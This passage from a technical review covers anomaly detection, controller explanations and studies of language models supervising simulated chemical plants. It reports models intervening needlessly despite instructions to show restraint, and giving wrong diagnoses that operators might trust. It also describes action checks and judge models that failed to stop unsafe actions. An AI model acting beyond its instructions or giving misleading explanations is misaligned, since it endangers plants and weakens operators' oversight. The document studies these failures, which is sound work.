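where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the random shocks that hit the process, $\psi_j$ is the share of a shock still present *j* readings later, and $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the measurement. An index of 0 means that the controller is doing as well as it could, and an index near 1 that it is far from doing so.

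Suppose the tank's level is read once a minute and takes three minutes to respond to the valve. A shock has a variance of 0.5, and 80% of it remains after one minute and 60% after two. The minimum variance is (1 + 0.8² + 0.6²) × 0.5 = 1. If the actual variance is 4, the index is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so a better controller could in principle remove three quarters of the variance.

Harris and Seppala write in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* that the index became popular because engineers can estimate it from routine records, without disturbing the plant, as long as they know the delay. But minimum variance may be a poor goal, because reaching it can require unacceptably large valve movements. The paper describes modified versions of the index, including one in which the engineer chooses how quickly the reading should return to its target.

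The same caution applies to an AI controller that lets the level wander to save energy. Its index would be high even when it is working as intended, so a sudden rise would be more worrying than a high value. The basic formula also assumes that the controller is linear and that no valve is at its limit, and an AI controller may violate both assumptions.

*A practical approach for large-scale controller performance assessment, diagnosis, and improvement* (Paulonis and Cox, 2002) describes a system at Eastman Chemical that applied a version of the index to more than 14,000 PID controllers in 40 plants. The system took data directly from the control systems because the company's data historians compressed theirs too heavily for the analysis. On one reactor, the index for a level controller jumped towards 1 after a shutdown, and a separate test suggested faulty hardware. The average error was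 still only about 1% of the level's range, so the engineers could have the valve checked at a convenient time. On another loop, most of the tests suggested a bad valve, but a mechanic inspected it quickly and said it "looks OK". Paulonis and Cox report that such quick inspections often miss significant problems.

This is useful field experience, but it comes from the company that built the system and concerns controllers whose rules engineers already understood.

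### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that is wrong once in a thousand tests sounds accurate. If it runs once a minute, it makes 1,440 tests a day and raises 1.44 false alarms. Over 30 days that comes to about 43. If the plant has one real fault a month and the detector catches 90% of faults, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 43.2} \approx 2\%$$

The workload is far below the 150 alarms a day considered acceptable for one operator under alarm standards. But an operator who has investigated 50 alerts and found 49 of them false will probably not look hard at the next one. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could give only about one false positive in every 48,000 tests.

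The usual remedy is persistence, which means raising an alarm only after several tests in a row exceed the limit. Vyas and Mercangöz require three. If tests were independent, three false positives in a row would occur about once in 1,900 years. In a real plant, the tests are far from independent, because a temperature that is slightly high now will probably still be high in a minute. *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components* finds no clear recommendation for handling such correlated readings in PCA monitoring.

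The next table assumes that each false positive has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and counts an unbroken run as one alert. It also compares a strong fault, which exceeds the limit in 90% of tests, with a weak fault, which exceeds it in 30%.

| Tests in a row required | False alerts a month | Average time to catch a strong fault | Average time to catch a weak fault |
|---|---|---|---|
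| 1 | 22 | 1.1 min | 3.3 min |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.7 min | 51 min |
| 5 | 1.4 | 6.9 min | 9.8 hours |

Waiting for five tests instead of one raises the share of alerts that are real from 4% to 40%, provided that the detector still catches 90% of faults. It may catch a smaller share of weak faults, because many could end or do their damage within ten hours. A plant can use a quick detector for strong deviations and a CUSUM for weak ones. The fast tank overflows in five minutes, and even waiting for three tests uses up most of that time.

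These figures depend heavily on the assumed 50%. A company should run the detector on several months of its own healthy data and count the alerts before connecting the detector to anything.

### Results on simulators

Most published results come from the Tennessee Eastman simulator, the benchmark plant mentioned earlier. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that are really faulty) with recall (the share of faulty readings that the detector flags):

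$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 neural-network detectors. The best scored 0.970, but an untrained network came eleventh with 0.933, and seven trained networks got the same score to four decimal places.

High F1 scores are easy to get on this benchmark because most of the test readings are taken during a fault. In the version that *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) uses, each test has 960 readings and the fault begins at the 161st. A detector that flagged every reading would catch all 800 fault readings with 83% precision, for an F1 of 0.91. The paper's best method scored lower, at 0.896, even though it is much more useful than a permanent alert because it keeps false alarms low.

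Detection delays are a better indication of whether an operator would have time to act. *Interpretable Fault Detection using Projections of Mutual Information Matrix* (2020) reports delays for the same simulator, which records a reading every three minutes. On a sticking-valve fault, the paper's method raised an alert after 24 minutes and another method after 72. A third method raised a false alarm 54 minutes before the fault began.

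The standard PCA method can also fail completely. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the simulator together and introduced each fault into only one of them. PCA missed every fault, while methods that allow for curved relationships between measurements did not. The paper links these curved relationships to the plant's feedback loops.

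### Results on real equipment

Real data from chemical processes has been scarce because companies treat it as confidential. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published what they call the first collection of such data for detecting abnormal behaviour. It includes labelled data from a running BASF process and from laboratory and pilot plants.

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detectors on a small distillation plant in Germany. Some faults, such as clogging and operator errors, occurred naturally, and the researchers induced others.

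| Data | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman simulator | 0.859 | 0.911 |
| Pilot plant, water | 0.428 | 0.531 |
| Pilot plant, butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| Pilot plant, a reactive ether mixture | 0.629 | 0.718 |

The team attributes the drop to three differences: the real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier, faults developed gradually instead of suddenly, and the control loops partly compensated for them. Because faults took 10 to 60 minutes to develop, waiting to detect them reliably delayed the alert.

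Even these scores may overstate how well the detectors work. In the butanol test data, 41% of readings were faulty, so flagging every reading would score about 0.58 by the ordinary formula, higher than the average detector's score. This comparison is rough because the benchmark scores how well flagged periods overlap with faulty ones. In a plant with one hour-long fault a month, only 0.14% of readings would be faulty, and the same detectors would have far lower precision.

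It is unclear whether neural networks are worth the trouble. In the pilot-plant benchmark, the best ones had an average F1 of 0.624, against 0.562 for the best classical methods. But *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) allowed each of 11 detectors a 0.1% false-alarm rate and found that detection rates on a simulator did not carry over to a real sodium test facility, where neural networks did worst. The two studies used different faults, tuning and scoring. A company would do well to start with PCA, which is cheaper to run and easier to explain, and replace it only if another method does better on the company's own data.

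Vendors' accounts are weaker evidence than either study. For example, PROCESS Worldwide's *Use AI to make process automation relevant to business drivers* promotes a cloud-based Siemens product that learns which anomalies affect a plant's profits. Before buying such a product, a company should ask how many faults it caught at a comparable plant, how long it took to catch them, and how many false alarms it raised.

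### When the pattern of normal running misleads

A detector that watches only the main readings can't detect a fault that the controller compensates for. Some designers aim for such compensation. In *Machine Learning for Industrial Processes*, Nian (2020) developed a learned control system for a distillation tower that was meant to keep working despite faults. The detector therefore needs the controller's outputs too, as in the simulated plant with eight controllers. In the heat exchanger table, the valve position revealed the fouling.

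Legitimate changes cause the opposite problem, false alarms. A detector fitted at full production may raise constant alerts when the plant runs at 70%, because the normal relationships between flows and temperatures have changed. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one operating mode is not guaranteed to work in another. Vyas and Mercangöz included runs at 70% and 85% throughput in their training data, which helps with changes that engineers can foresee. Start-ups are harder to handle. The pilot-plant benchmark left out start-ups and shutdowns, and Blakely's facility ran almost entirely at steady state, so neither result supports relying on a detector during those periods. Retraining the AI controller can also cause false alarms, because the new policy may move the valves in an unfamiliar but harmless pattern.

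Refitting the detector on recent data stops these alerts, but it can make the detector treat a fault as normal. In the earlier example, fouling opened the steam valve by about 7.5 points a week at a constant load. A detector fitted to the clean exchanger would exceed its SPE limit within the first week. If a program refits the detector every night on the previous seven days, the valve is never more than about 4 points from the recent average, and the detector might not raise an alert until the valve is fully open. Engineers can prevent this by keeping a fixed set of data from a time when they know the equipment was healthy and testing every refitted detector against it.

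An operator may not know what to do even after a correct alert. The SPE is the sum of the measurements' squared prediction errors, so the detector can show how much each measurement contributes. For the suspicious reading in the heat exchanger table, the flow and the valve each contribute 2.25, half the total. Those contributions could come from a fouled exchanger, a flow meter that reads low, or a valve that is less open than its signal indicates. With dozens of measurements, one fault can also raise the contributions of many healthy ones.

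An alarm must require a timely response. An alert like this meets that rule only if the company has decided on a response that is safe whatever the cause, such as switching to the fallback controller. Otherwise the alert should go to an engineer, who can check the flow meter against another instrument before anyone changes how the plant runs.

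## Explaining the controller's decisions to operators

An operator who sees the tank's inlet valve open to 65% may want a short explanation, such as "mostly because the level is low". Attribution methods produce such explanations by assigning each of a learned policy's inputs a share of its action. They only need to run the policy with different inputs, so they work even when nobody can interpret its weights.

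### Dividing an action among its inputs

Suppose the tank's controller reads only the level and a demand forecast. By default, with the level at 50% and ordinary demand, it opens the valve to 40%. Now the level is low, the forecast is high and the valve is at 65%. Engineers can rerun the controller's policy with only one of the two inputs changed.

| Level (A) | Demand forecast (B) | Valve |
|---|---|---|
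| Default | Default | 40% |
| Low | Default | 50% |
| Default | High | 45% |
| Low | High | 65% |

On their own, the two changes open the valve by 10 and 5 points, but together they open it by 25. The extra 10 points come from the combination, so it isn't obvious which input should get them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share out the winnings in a cooperative game, averages over the orders in which the inputs could have changed. The level adds 10 points if it changes first and 20 if it changes second, so it receives 15. The forecast adds 5 or 15, so it receives 10. For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

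$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where *f* is the policy's output and *S* is the set of inputs that changed before *i* in that order. The shares always add up to the total change. With 50 inputs there are about a million billion combinations, so in practice a program samples some of the orders. Two hundred orders would take about 10,000 runs of the policy.

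The answer depends on the default. If the operator compares the present with an hour ago, when the forecast was already high and the valve was at 45%, the method attributes all 20 points to the level. The method can also give the controller combinations of inputs that could not occur in practice. If a controller reads two sensors on the same tank, changing only one creates a combination that may never have appeared in its training, so its output may mean very little.

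Even a well-chosen attribution describes only the policy's calculation. The level reading gets 15 points whether it is low because of a leak, heavy demand or a failed sensor, so the attribution doesn't identify the physical cause. It also doesn't show whether 65% was the right opening, since the output of a policy that badly overreacts to low levels can be divided among its inputs just as neatly. Its main use is to show the operator which reading to check. If one sensor accounts for nearly all of an odd movement, the operator can compare its reading with that of the interlock's own sensor.

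Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether the influential readings from their statistical detector could be used to identify a fault's cause. When the detector first confirmed a fault, fixed rules ranked possible causes using the readings that had contributed most, along with alarms and pump states. The rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, did so in 18. Both had a true fault among their top three every time. Most mistakes involved faults that look alike early on, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor. An operator might do better with all three candidates and a way to tell them apart than with the top one alone.

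### Copying the controller with a simpler policy

Attribution explains one action at a time. To describe the controller's behaviour as a whole, engineers can train a surrogate policy, a much simpler model that imitates the controller. They run the controller in many situations, record its actions, and fit a short formula or a small decision tree to the data.

For the tank, the surrogate might be "40%, plus 10 points if the level is low, plus 5 if the forecast is high". An operator can learn this rule in a minute. It matches the controller in three of the four situations, but when the level is low and the forecast is high, the surrogate gives 55% and the controller gives 65%. If that combination occurs 1% of the time, the surrogate is right 99% of the time, but the operator is most likely to want an explanation during the 1% when it is wrong.

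An average match is therefore a poor guide to whether a surrogate is good enough. The company should also measure the match during upsets and near limits, and show the surrogate's output beside the real command so the operator can see when they differ. A larger tree would match more closely, but one with a thousand branches is hardly easier to read than the network. Engineers must also refit the surrogate whenever they retrain the controller.

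The company could instead let the simple policy run the valve. The explanation would then be exact, but the company would lose whatever benefit the network's extra 10 points provided.

### A language model in charge of setpoints

Operators usually want to hear that the feed composition has changed or that a pump has failed, rather than see a score for each input. Language models can write the kind of explanation operators want, and some researchers also let the models decide how to respond. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested such models on the Tennessee Eastman simulator.

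Each model worked above the plant's ordinary control loops and could not move valves. It could change nine setpoints, switch on extra control loops that engineers had already designed, run one of four prepared procedures (such as a 25% production cut), do nothing or shut the plant down. It made a decision when a new alarm arrived or two hours had passed, and each time it had to choose a diagnosis from a list of 12.

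Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 matched episodes of 48 simulated hours per configuration. In 15 episodes, the right decision was to do nothing. In another 15, the basic loops alone would let the reactor pressure reach its trip limit. The remaining nine required a change of product grade.

| What supervised the basic loops | Episodes without a trip (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Correct diagnosis reached and kept (of 39) | Average production (m³) |
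|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed rules | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort (primary model) | 39 | 9 | 22 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 24 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 10 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 15 | 1,058 |

The primary model avoided every trip, but so did full conventional control, which also produced more. The models started without the extra loops used in full control, and could recover the plant largely by switching them on. This is useful when someone has left those loops off, but it doesn't show that a language model controls the plant better than conventional control does.

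The diagnoses were much less reliable than the control. The primary model's first diagnosis was right in only 10 of 39 episodes. It named a correct cause at some point in 33 episodes, but kept a correct one to the end in only 22. An operator would often have read a wrong explanation, or seen the model drop a correct one.

An action can work even when the explanation that came with it is wrong. The nine fixed rules avoided every trip but kept a correct diagnosis in only three episodes. Alhazmi also trained a separate program to classify faults, and it was right about 52% of the time. Choosing actions from its labels still avoided a trip in all 16 test cases, because one of the extra sets of loops could prevent a trip in almost any fault.

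Across the four configurations, the models also acted in 40 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, although they were instructed to show restraint and given an exact forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. Only one of those 40 episodes ended in a trip, but an operator would have seen a diagnosis beside each action and might reasonably have assumed there was a problem to solve.

### How actions that passed the check tripped the plant

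Three of the 156 episodes under the language models ended in a trip, even though every action carried out had passed an automatic check. The check first applied fixed limits, such as the maximum change to a setpoint. For changes to setpoints or control loops, it then simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected any action that would cause a trip, make one happen sooner, or push the reactor's pressure or temperature too close to a limit.

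This can go wrong with a simple tank. Suppose the tank starts at 50% and trips at 20%, and two different actions each lower its level by 2 points an hour for eight hours. Either action alone would leave the level at 34%. A supervisor takes the first action at the start, and the check forecasts a level of 38% after six hours. Two hours later, the level is 46% and the supervisor proposes the second action. The check forecasts 22% after another six hours, which is still acceptable. But the second action then has two more hours to run, and the tank trips an hour after the forecast ends.

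In one episode, the feed composition was varying and the basic loops would have coped, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and made five changes between hours 4.0 and 9.6, including a production cut and several new setpoints. Together, the changes started a large swing in the level of the stripper, a vessel near the end of the process that absorbs changes from everything upstream. The level fell too low at hour 16.5, 6.9 hours after the last action. The check on the model's actions had no minimum margin for vessel levels, so an action could pass even if it left the stripper nearly empty after six hours.

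Wrong diagnoses contributed to the other two trips. Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve, and adjusted vessel levels before correcting the composition. In another episode, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a feed problem, but about half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and acted on that.

Alhazmi proposes checking sequences of actions, requiring new evidence before a model drops a verified diagnosis, and blocking any action if the forecast is acceptable without it. This last rule could return a lot of work to operators. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cautious version of the rule meant the plant ran without handing over to an operator about 41% of the time, down from 100%.

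The simulator in these checks had the plant's exact state and the disturbance as inputs. That information is never available in a real plant, so the check would probably be less accurate in practice. Its contribution is unclear even in these tests, because the primary model also avoided every trip with the check switched off.

### One missing number

The text summary given to the models at each decision also affected the results. At first it listed the margin to every safety limit and the time left before reaching it, but gave the product grade only as a target and a measurement, without the difference between them. When the target fell from 54% to 40% with no other disturbance, the primary model could have calculated the gap from those two numbers, but it did nothing in all three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target.

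Alhazmi then added the difference to the summary, in the same format as the safety margins, and left the model and its instructions unchanged. The model corrected the grade in every run, and the error in that scenario fell to 0.2 points.

If the model failed to take a quantity into account, its explanation will leave that quantity out too. An operator relying on the explanation can read a sensible account of pressures and temperatures without noticing that the product grade is missing. A fixed display of targets and deviations would protect against this, because it shows the same quantities regardless of which ones the model used.

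### Checking the action separately from the explanation

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of deciding whether a simulated plant should receive the commands a language model proposed. Their framework, OperAItor, gave models the same 20 fault scenarios that the researchers had used to test diagnosis. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The models proposed up to three commands at a time, with a justification.

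| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano: stops (of 20) | GPT-5 nano: seconds per decision | Llama 3.2 3B: stops (of 20) | Llama 3.2 3B: seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 8 | 13 | 138 |
| Second call to the same model, as a judge | 6 | 20 | 15 | 164 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 118 | 12 | 109 |
| Written rules on evidence, hazard and authority | 5 | 28 | 7 | 90 |
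| Written rules and simulation | 7 | 99 | 9 | 191 |

Of these checks, the judge is the most like an operator who reads an explanation and decides whether it is convincing. It reviewed the proposed commands along with the diagnosis and evidence, but could not test what the commands would do. It helped slightly in one column and hurt in the other. In an earlier series, where GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, the plant stopped 11 times with the judge and 9 times without any check.

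Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. Llama's drop from 13 stops to 7 is less likely to be. But the written rules also required the model to fill in a structured record and identified what was missing, which may have helped more than the blocking did.

A reason that fits the symptoms can still lead to the wrong action. In one case, a drum was leaking and the unchecked model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which made the controller withdraw more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of the 46 it would have lasted if nobody had acted. In follow-up trials on selected failures, models kept proposing more outflow from a draining drum even when they had the relevant information.

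The written rules come from a framework in *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) for judging a proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A proposal is rejected if it fails any of five gates: a complete record, valid evidence, an understanding of the hazard, permission under the plant's procedures, and acceptable physical consequences. A model that can't identify the fault may still pass by recommending that the operator hold the process steady, verify a reading or call someone with more authority.

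Misra and colleagues warn that "explanations can sound credible even when the proposed action is unsafe", and a good explanation can't compensate for a failed gate. They report no results for any model. In OperAItor, the gates blocked 12 of 20 proposals that Vyas and Mercangöz designed to be inadmissible. As with any runtime monitor, the result depends on how completely someone has written down the plant's rules.

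### Looking up the reasons in a power plant

A language model is more reliable when it only has to explain facts that other software has found. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant from the equipment maker GE Vernova that works this way at two gas power plants. Staff use it to investigate alarms and shutdowns. It can read plant data but can't send commands.

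The plant's control logic consists of tens of thousands of small blocks connected by signals. To find out what can trigger a shutdown, an engineer has to trace the connections backwards, which can take hours. The assistant keeps these connections in a database built from the control system's export. When someone asks a question, fixed software finds the relevant blocks and signals, and the language model explains them. The model also interprets questions that simple rules can't classify.

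In an earlier version, the language model chose what to look up. Fu and Gabriel compared the two designs on 40 questions, each asked three times.

| | Model chooses the searches | Fixed software searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct | 85% | 94% |
| Median time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| 95% of answers arrive within | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Overlap in evidence between repeated runs (1 is identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

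Another language model graded the answers, and all the questions concerned the area around one alarm, so the 94% is not an estimate of accuracy in daily use. It matters more for an audit that two engineers who ask the same question receive the same blocks and signals as evidence, even if the wording differs.

The team also replayed a shutdown from October 2025. The assistant used the control logic to identify a possible cause of the protection signal, a disagreement between a valve's commanded and measured positions. Separate software then checked the measurements in the historian and confirmed that this had occurred. The command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved.

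This works because engineers wrote the control logic, so there is a true list of reasons to look up, which a learned policy lacks. For an AI controller, the same design could reliably retrieve what the log contains, but a language model explaining why the network set a valve to one position rather than another would be guessing, unless it had an attribution or a replay to work from.

### Experiments with people

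None of the results so far involve operators. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested AI advice on 48 volunteers, mostly students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. All of them had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had a panel that identified the likely fault and recommended actions, including exact values for some settings.

| Scenario | First action, without AI advice | First action, with AI advice | Required adjustment, without AI advice | Required adjustment, with AI advice |
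|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Temperature control fails | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

People with the advice took their first action significantly sooner in the first two scenarios and made the required adjustment significantly sooner in the second. In the third scenario, which was the most complicated, neither difference was statistically significant. People with the advice also reported less frustration, but their overall workload ratings were about the same.

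The group with AI advice seemed to understand less of what was going on. They scored lower on situation awareness when the researchers asked them questions during the scenarios. A questionnaire afterwards found no difference, perhaps because people don't know what they have missed.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analyse what appears to be the same experiment, so their paper adds detail but not independent confirmation. They found that serious consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about equally common in both groups. People with the panel acted sooner, but this did not clearly improve the outcome for the plant. Eye tracking showed them looking mainly at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures.

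Participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster. Those who rated its suggestions as easier to understand tended to have better situation awareness, but the paper doesn't list this correlation among those that remained significant under a stricter statistical test. Causation could also run the other way in either case. For example, someone who already understands the process will find the advice easier to follow.

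### Catching errors or raising trust

In this experiment, the researchers treated the AI's advice as optimal and counted departures from it as errors, so a volunteer who accepted every suggestion without thinking would have done well. The results therefore can't show whether operators would catch a bad suggestion.

A trial can show this only if it includes wrong advice and reports how often operators accept it. Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions, five of them wrong. Without explanations, operators accept 80, including four of the wrong ones. Adding explanations could then have two effects.

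| | Right suggestions accepted (of 95) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 | 4 |
| Explanation raises trust | 90 | 4.75 on average |
| Explanation helps people judge | 90 | 1 |

The bottom two rows look nearly identical in a trial where all the advice is right. Operators act faster, accept more of the advice and say they trust the system, so the company could conclude that the explanations work. But if the explanations only raise trust, they make over-reliance worse.

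Current evidence does not justify relying on explanations to help operators catch errors. Some probably help, mainly those that contain something the operator can check against an independent source. For example, an operator can check "The valve opened because the level sensor reads 46%" against a second sensor, but has no way to check "The valve opened to optimise the process". The diagnoses in Alhazmi's study fall in between, since an operator could sometimes test a claim about feed composition with a laboratory sample, though not always soon enough.

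### Whether the explanation arrives in time

Computing an attribution can take longer than making the decision. If a policy takes 2 milliseconds per run, an attribution that needs 10,000 runs takes about 20 seconds, which is fast enough for the slow tank but too slow for a car's 50-millisecond loop. Google's cooling controller would have to score up to 100,000 combinations in each run, or up to a billion for one explanation. A surrogate can provide an explanation almost instantly because engineers fitted it beforehand.

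*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as suitable for slow supervisory tasks that can wait tens of seconds, but not for processes that need a reaction in milliseconds. Even faults that develop over minutes can be too fast for some models. In OperAItor, one pump failure stopped the plant after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the detector needed two minutes to confirm the same kind of failure, which would leave just under five minutes to respond. GPT-5 nano with the written rules took 28 seconds on average, but Mistral 7B took almost seven minutes when a simulation checked its proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during every decision, so these delays did not affect their results.

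*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that gives the language model a deadline. If the model has not produced a valid plan by then, a safety fallback takes over. The same rule would make sense for explanations. If an operator can't tell within a set time whether an unusual action is sound, the AI should lose control of the equipment involved.

The operator also needs time to read and check the explanation. In the earlier example, diagnosis took eight of the 13 minutes between the tank's alarm and the end of the response. If a good explanation cut diagnosis to one minute, the response would finish after 66 minutes instead of 73 for the slow tank, and after nine minutes for the fast tank, which overflows in five. For the fast tank, an explanation is useful only after the interlock has closed the inlet, when the operator has to decide whether to return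 control of the valve to the AI.
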